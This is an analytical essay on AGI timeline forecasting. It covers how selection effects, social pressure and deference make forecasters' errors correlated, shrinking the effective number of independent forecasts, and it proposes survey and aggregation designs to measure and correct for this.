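A group can come to agree more without any secrecy, pressure or copying if people who find its arguments weak choose other work. Suppose 100 people hear an argument that AGI will arrive by 2035, and 30 are convinced. Expecting AGI that soon is a strong reason to work on AI, so 24 of the 30 take jobs in the field, while only 7 of the other 70 do. The field now has 31 people, and 77% of them are convinced, compared with 30% of everyone who heard the argument, even though none of them has changed their mind.

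A newcomer could correct for this if she knew what percentage of each group had stayed. Eighty per cent of the convinced people stayed, so she would divide 24 by 0.8 and get 30. Ten per cent of the unconvinced people stayed, so she would divide 7 by 0.1 and get 70. In practice she won't know either percentage, because people who decided years ago that AI was a waste of time don't usually answer surveys about it.

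Selection also affects the arguments. Sempere pointed out that people who were already persuaded had developed most of the arguments about AI risk. In the example, if each of the 31 people thinks of one new argument a year for their own side, after five years a newcomer will find 120 arguments for AGI by 2035 and 35 against. If all 100 had stayed, she would have found 150 for and 350 against. Even if she reads every argument carefully and defers to nobody, her independent impression might be lopsided.

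The people who stay may still be right. Most people who work on vaccines think that vaccines work, and they are better judges of that than people who lost interest in biology at school. The 24 who stayed may have understood the argument best.

Selection can also make a group more sceptical. If university researchers who expect AGI soon leave for laboratories, those who remain will have longer timelines on average, though again nobody has changed their mind. This may partly explain why Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading laboratories. Someone who moved between the two would hear a different consensus in each and might reasonably think that everyone was conforming.

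People can also use selection effects to dismiss others' forecasts. One forum user thought Open Philanthropy and the average funder had timelines two or three times as long as the median safety researcher's. The user suspected that funders ignored the gap because they believed people became safety researchers only if they were already optimistic about bigger models. Even if the funders were right about that, they might have corrected too much, because they couldn't know how many doubters had stayed out of the field.

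Yudkowsky thought that both selection and the wish to please a funder had affected what researchers said. Neither he nor anyone else who described these pressures had an estimate of how much each contributed.

### How to measure the pressure

If Taylor's account is true, at least one respected person discouraged at least one researcher from writing about timelines. Testimony like this can't show how common such pressure was or whether it changed anyone's forecast. Counting the stories on each side won't help, because people who felt no pressure seldom write about it.

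Suppose 50 researchers feel pressure to shorten their timelines and 100 feel pressure to lengthen them. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second write about it, readers will find five accounts of pressure towards short timelines and two of pressure towards long ones. They would conclude that the pressure is mostly towards short timelines, even though twice as many researchers feel pressure towards long ones.

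Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. That would include people who would never write an essay, but they would still have to notice the pressure and admit to it.

An experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers would ask 400 people who work on AI for their median year for AGI, using one definition for everyone. They would tell a random half that their answers were anonymous, and the other half that each answer would be published under the person's name. Because the split was random, the two groups should have the same private beliefs on average. If the anonymous answers averaged 2045 and the named ones 2040, the expectation of being named would have made people's stated forecasts about five years earlier.

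The experiment would need to be fairly large. If individual medians typically differ from the average by about 15 years (a standard deviation of 15), the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 is

√(15²/200 + 15²/200) = 1.5 years

A five-year difference would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but a two-year difference easily could. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 years, and even a two-year difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. AI Impacts has twice had more than 1,500 respondents, so a survey of roughly that size is possible.

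The organisers could also vary the audience by telling some people that a funder would see their names and answers, others that their colleagues would, and others that an AI laboratory would. If people gave earlier dates to laboratories and later dates to university colleagues, Taylor and Yudkowsky could both be right about the places they knew. The design would work only if people believed the promise of anonymity, and the organisers would have to show the answers that were not anonymous to the audiences they had named.

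This would measure pressure on what people say, but Ana might have given up her own view years before anyone surveyed her. To test whether a community changes beliefs, organisers of a Bay Area fellowship could ask all applicants for anonymous timelines, then choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery. A year later they would ask everyone again, including people who lost the lottery and people who had left AI. The winners and losers would all have wanted to move, so if the winners' timelines had shortened by three years more than the losers', the fellowship would probably be the cause.

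The winners might also have seen better evidence in the Bay Area. The organisers could reduce that difference by giving the losers access to the same models and papers, but the losers would still miss the informal conversations there.

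## What many dependent forecasts are worth

If the 91 people who told Clarke whom they deferred to had also each given a date for AGI, the average would have contained much less information than 91 independent forecasts, because many of them deferred to Cotra or Kokotajlo. Statisticians have a formula for how much less, but nobody knows one of its inputs for AGI.

### The effective number of forecasts

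Suppose each forecaster's date for AGI typically misses by 15 years (the standard deviation of the error), and the errors are independent. Some forecasts will be too early and others too late, so their errors partly cancel in an average. The average of ten forecasts typically misses by 15/√10, or about 4.7 years, and the average of 91 by about 1.6 years.

Errors that people share don't cancel, so a mistake in METR's trend would remain in the average of all the forecasts that extend it.

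Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If k people each have an error with variance σ² (the square of the typical error), the variance of their average's error is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This n is the effective number of forecasts. As more people join, it approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

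| Correlation between errors (r) | What 10 forecasts are worth | What 91 forecasts are worth | The most any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At r = 0.3, going from ten forecasters to 91 reduces the average's typical error only from 9.1 years to 8.3. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) examines how much one more expert adds when her errors resemble everyone else's. By the formula, an eleventh member of the group of ten would add about a twentieth of an independent forecast. An equally accurate outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would add one full independent forecast, more than any number of further members could. To get the full benefit, readers would have to give the outsider 27% of the weight, about three times her share in a simple average.

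Even Ana's sister Marta, who designs irrigation systems, might be worth asking. If her guesses typically miss by 40 years, each is worth only about a seventh as much as one group member's forecast. That is still three times what the eleventh colleague adds, as long as Marta hasn't heard the group's dates.

r measures how strongly forecasters' errors are correlated, not how much their forecasts agree. Ten people who look up tomorrow's sunrise in ten good almanacs will all give the same time, and their agreement is no reason to distrust them. Ana and Ben might disagree, forecasting 2045 and 2060, yet both be too late because they failed to foresee the same breakthrough.

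Estimating r requires many questions that the same people have answered and whose outcomes are known. AGI will arrive at most once, so r for forecasts of its arrival is unknown. The formula is still a useful warning that even a small correlation matters. If r were 0.1, all the AI researchers in the world would be worth fewer than ten independent ones.

### Agreeing with each other more than with the facts

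A shared error moves every forecaster's date without spreading the dates apart. People often judge a group's reliability by how much its members disagree, and shared errors make that judgment badly wrong. With 91 forecasters and r = 0.3, the dates would typically lie about 12.5 years from their average. Someone who assumed the forecasters were independent would conclude that the average was accurate to within about 1.3 years, when its typical error would be 8.3 years.

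Once the outcome is known, a researcher can compare how far forecasters missed with how much they disagreed. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, did this for financial analysts' forecasts of company profits between 1987 and 2004. For large American companies in the S&P index, which had about 16 analysts each, the typical error of the average forecast was about 10 times the typical disagreement between analysts. The ratio was about 7 for companies in the EU, 20 in Britain and Japan, and 40 for American companies as a whole.

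In a large group, the square of the ratio is about r/(1 − r), so a ratio of 10 implies that r is about 0.99. The 16 analysts' forecasts were therefore worth about as much as one forecast. For forecasts a year ahead, assuming that each company would repeat last year's profit would have been about as accurate as using the analysts' forecasts.

Guedj and Bouchaud argue that only copying can explain such ratios. If the public information about a company had been good, the analysts would have agreed and been right. They were badly wrong, so the information must have been ambiguous, and analysts interpreting it independently would have disagreed more.

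That conclusion is too strong, because some surprises affect every forecast equally. If 16 analysts independently forecast that a company will earn $100 million and its main factory then burns down, they will all miss by the same amount. Guedj and Bouchaud mention that companies may also release information that makes them look better than they are, which could mislead analysts who never speak to each other. A high ratio therefore shows that people shared errors, but not why. Copying is a reasonable suspicion in the analysts' case, because earlier research had found that analysts who made bolder forecasts tended to do better.

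The analysts made larger errors about companies on which they disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.46. So the wide range of dates forecast for AGI is some reason to think the question is hard, but if the range narrowed, that alone wouldn't make the forecasts more trustworthy.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Nobody can calculate the ratio for AGI dates before AGI arrives, but some narrower questions about AI already have answers, including several from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the first 38 outcomes with the participants' predictions. The participants gave these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

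| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress on all four questions. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But questions can be dependent, just as forecasters can be, and these all depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so a single misjudgement could have caused every miss.

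Whether the four questions are independent matters to anyone who uses the results to decide whom to trust. Suppose Ana starts out equally willing to believe either group about AI. If she treats the questions as independent, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and her confidence in them should rise from 50% to more than 98%. If the four questions together provide only as much evidence as one, the results favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, and her confidence should rise to about 72%.

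The superforecasters did no better on computing costs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that, by Epoch's estimates, their $35 million forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was already too low in 2023. Some participants had also relied on old price data and so predicted that computing power would cost more in future than it already did. A colleague with current prices could have given them a good reason to change their forecasts.

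Discussion seems to have made another forecast worse. The tournament's experts at first forecast a much higher cost for the largest training run in 2030 than the superforecasters did, but lowered their figure after talking to other participants. The superforecasters raised theirs only a little. One forum user who went through the full report thought that even the experts' first figure was too low and that the later one was much worse. Another saw groupthink among the superforecasters, and suggested that people who take part in many tournaments learn to defer to superforecasters because doing so usually works. The experts' change of mind looks like herding, but they may have found the arguments they heard convincing on their merits. One was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years.

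Forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The two medians were only $1 apart, but both were at least $3 too low. Forecasters also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to be hopeful about the technologies they study, though the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people.

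Later forecasts of AI progress were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The actual best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench's AI research tasks, but they were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. These two underestimates were far smaller than the tournament's. The survey's forecasts were also easier to make, because they looked only about a year ahead.

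Forecasters don't always underestimate progress either. Open Philanthropy pooled the questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no evidence that forecasts were generally too high or too low. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* notes that when forecasters overestimated progress, they usually did so badly. The outcome was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the range they had given than anywhere else below their median.

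People can also learn from an error they all made. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, had commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, and the forecasts turned out far too low. In mid-2022 he published his own predictions for the following year. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU.

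Forecasters who underestimate AI progress on benchmarks don't necessarily predict AGI too late, because their AGI date also depends on how well they think benchmark scores predict the ability to do people's jobs. Someone who underestimates benchmark progress might also wrongly assume that a system with a perfect score could do almost any office work. The second mistake pushes their AGI date earlier, which can offset the delay from the first.

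The superforecasters' views on computing costs show that the two kinds of forecast can be only loosely connected. When Hadshar put their figures into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75%, defining it as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. They evidently disagreed with much more of Cotra's reasoning than her cost estimates, so correcting those costs wouldn't have given them short timelines.

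A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves its question on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. Both groups would look bad if he has, but the result would barely distinguish between them if he hasn't.

### Should forecasters defer?

People who want forecasters to defer more can cite the accuracy of pooled forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. Pooling doesn't help when everyone makes the same errors, so the participants' errors must have differed to some extent. Even so, the median did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, perhaps because pooling couldn't remove the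 errors that participants shared.

Picking one good forecaster to follow is harder. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. The most accurate participants therefore held much the same range of views about the end of the century as a random selection of participants would have.

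Thomas Larsen, a contributor to *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that the views of superforecasters should barely change anyone's mind about AI. He would defer to people who had a good record in the specific field in question, who had succeeded in a field that selects strongly for being right, such as mathematics, or who kept making arguments he couldn't fault. He would also defer to someone honest and much smarter than he was. He thought superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI. Their benchmark forecasts had been poor, and the few he had talked to seemed reasonable but knew little about the subject.

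A former Metaculus employee agreed, and remembered asking professional forecasters about their timelines and often finding that they had never heard the arguments for AI transforming the world. Like the error in Marta's guess, the errors in their forecasts might have been independent of other forecasters' errors, but large.

Larsen also thought people should generally state their own view without deferring, even if they expect this to make them wrong more often. He argued that when everyone keeps adjusting to everyone else, people have fewer new ideas, and most end up with a vaguer version of a belief that somebody else could have justified properly. Forecasters help the group more when they say something the others don't already know.

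In the example of the five equally well-informed forecasters, if each one's own estimate typically misses by 15 years and their errors are independent, the average of the five typically misses by 6.7 years. After four of them move halfway towards the fifth, who is famous, each of the four typically misses by only 10.6 years, so moving was a sensible decision for each of them. But the average now typically misses by 9.5 years, because the famous forecaster's estimate makes up 60% of it. The five forecasts together are now only as accurate as 2.5 independent ones.

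Deference can make the average forecast more accurate if the famous person is a better forecaster than the others. If that person typically misses by 7.5 years, half as much as the others, the average misses by 6.2 years without deference and 5.4 with it. So the case against deferring is strongest when nobody can tell who the good forecasters are, and nobody has a track record on AGI dates that would show this.

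A critic replied to Larsen that forecasting AI takes broad knowledge of regulation, business and technology, and that nobody has a track record in all three. The critic thought that pooling several somewhat independent opinions would probably beat one person's inside view, even an expert's. The critic added that people who find no clear expert tend to give their own opinion more weight, usually too much. If Ana decides that neither the superforecasters nor the laboratory leaders know when AGI will arrive, her own forecast of 2045 does not become more accurate.

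The critic also accused Larsen of circular reasoning, because Larsen was using his own views about AI to decide that people who disagreed with him reasoned badly. Larsen accepted that he was relying on his own views, but didn't think this was circular. He thought it made sense to defer to people who make correct arguments and not to those who don't, and he could only use his own judgment to tell which arguments were correct. That is fair, but it means that a community could dismiss every outsider in good faith while its members all shared the same mistake.

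Following Larsen's advice to ignore others' conclusions also isn't enough to make people independent. The critic pointed out that the people around a forecaster influence which counterarguments she looks for and what she takes for granted before she starts. Suppose Ana and Ben each build a timeline model from scratch without looking at anyone's dates. If they both learned about AI from the same forum, they may both assume that automating AI research is the main step to AGI, because they have rarely met anyone who doubts it. Their two inside views would then contain much the same error.

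Nobody can forecast AGI without relying on others at all. One LessWrong writer noted that doing so would mean learning machine learning from scratch and ignoring every existing forecast. The same writer had earlier considered, half jokingly, rolling a die to pick a forecaster and planning a career around that person's forecast. But someone who blindly copies a forecaster's date doesn't know which news should change it, and has to wait for the forecaster to revise it.

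Larsen's critic suggested arguing from one's own view while acting on a more cautious one that takes other people's views into account. This removes much of the conflict, because the five forecasters could publish their own estimates and each use the average to decide what to do. The group's error would stay at 6.7 years, and each forecaster would act on an estimate with that same error. At least one forecaster already does something similar. This forum user's independent view gives AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years, and the user usually states probabilities close to that view, specifically to avoid deference cascades. The view that takes other people into account has a somewhat later median and a wider range. But the user finds it hard to separate the two views completely after talking to so many people about the question.

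### Better ways to collect and report forecasts

Forecasters could start by naming the people they rely on. Clarke suggested that someone without a view of their own might say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, or that they don't know whom to defer to. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* did this, saying they had moved to later dates because of Matthew Barnett, and to earlier ones partly because of Yudkowsky and partly after noticing ways to improve AI quickly. Anyone collecting forecasts could use those few lines to avoid counting Barnett's or Yudkowsky's views twice.

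The reader also admitted they had probably forgotten some people, so the names are incomplete evidence. Names can also increase deference if newcomers treat them as recommendations. Someone who hears ten people say they follow Cotra may decide to follow her too.

An organiser learns more if each forecaster gives two dates. Ana could say that she would put AGI at 2045 on her own, but at 2035 after listening to her colleagues. An organiser who is combining many people's forecasts should use the 2045, because the colleagues' dates will already be in the average. Someone asking only Ana should probably use the 2035. The drawback is that people have to keep the two dates separate, and journalists will probably print whichever is more exciting. Ana may also be tempted to move her "independent" date closer to 2035 so that the gap doesn't make her look out of touch.

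Collecting forecasts blind doesn't require people to remember where their opinions came from. Participants in the 2022 tournament first answered alone, and without those answers nobody could have discovered that the experts cut their cost forecast after discussion. But the method takes a lot of effort. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

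A survey that stopped after the blind round would also miss the benefits of discussion, such as replacing out-of-date prices. A better design would record people's first answers, let them exchange evidence, then record their second answers and keep both sets. If the average moved a long way, the organisers could ask participants why they had changed their answers. Those who cited a new price list would have learned something, while those who could cite only a respected colleague would probably have deferred.

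Blind collection should work better on new questions, such as next year's score on a test that nobody has forecast yet, than on the date of AGI, because it can't remove the influence of what people have already heard.

Metaculus could apply the same idea by hiding the community prediction from each user until they enter a forecast. Hiding it from everyone for the first week would help less with AGI, because the main questions have been open for years and many users know roughly what the site predicts. Either rule would annoy people who come only to read the number, and under the first, some of them would enter a random date to see it. The site could instead show the number to readers who don't want to forecast, and exclude any forecasts they make later from a separate "blind" average. Comparing that average with the ordinary one would show whether people who had seen the crowd's date gave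 different answers, though the two groups might also differ in other ways.

People who combine published forecasts can check which ones share sources before averaging them. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision-maker should combine expert opinions that are dependent because the experts share information. Suppose a civil servant has four forecasts for AGI. Three extend METR's trend and give 2030, 2032 and 2034, while the fourth comes from a survey and gives 2042. A simple average is 2034.5. If she decides that the first three amount to one forecast, she should average their mean, 2032, with 2042, which gives 2037.

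Treating the three forecasters as one overcorrects if they also used their own judgement. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the survey's, the three are worth 1.5 independent forecasts under the formula. They should then get 60% of the weight, which gives an answer of 2036. The three methods' answers differ by only two and a half years, far less than the uncertainty in any of the forecasts. The more important correction would be to her confidence, because she has the equivalent of 2.5 independent forecasts and thought she had four.

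However, she would have had to guess the correlation of 0.5, and someone who wanted a later date could choose a higher one to get it. She can reduce this risk by choosing the correlation before she looks at the dates. Tracing sources also takes time and is possible only when forecasters describe their methods, so a careless forecast with no citations could look more independent than a careful one with a full list of sources.

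Recruiting people who make different mistakes might be more efficient than adding more similar forecasters. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology into AGI forecasting, which currently draws on a narrow set of methods. Many of them would initially know less about AI than current forecasters. They would need to learn about it without simply adopting those forecasters' views, so the organisers should record each newcomer's forecast before giving them the reading list.
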